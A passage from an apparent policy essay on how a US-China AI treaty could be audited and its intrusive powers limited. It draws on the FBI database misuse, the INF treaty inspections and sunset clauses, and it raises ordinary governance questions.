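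Independent auditors could check who had opened which records and why. In 2023 the US government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had misused a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for searches on donors to a congressional campaign. By then the FBI had tightened its rules, and its searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90% in a year, though one large hacking case had inflated the earlier figure. Auditors also need protection from the governments they check, so neither country should be able to dismiss a treaty's auditors on its own. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that reviews American counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, leaving it with too few to function fully.

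Public reports could give the number of inspections, the reasons for them, and how often anyone saw readable customer data, without revealing military sites or company secrets. The reports would put more pressure on a government that faces a free press and contested elections, so they would probably restrain Washington more than Beijing. A government could leave secret searches out of the reports, so auditors would need to check the totals against the access records.

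Expiry dates have a mixed record. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001, as the treaty required, but both sides had destroyed the missiles long before. The law behind the FBI's database also had an end date, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and in 2024 widened the range of businesses that must help with surveillance. If an entire AI treaty expired on a known date, each side would prepare to race as the date approached.

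States could instead keep the chip register and the training cap in force and let only the most intrusive powers lapse. Access to readable conversations, searches of private premises and any power of remote shutdown might end after two years unless both countries renewed them. The treaty could also bar its rules from extending automatically to household computers. If small computers became dangerous, governments would have to negotiate a new agreement and defend it in public.
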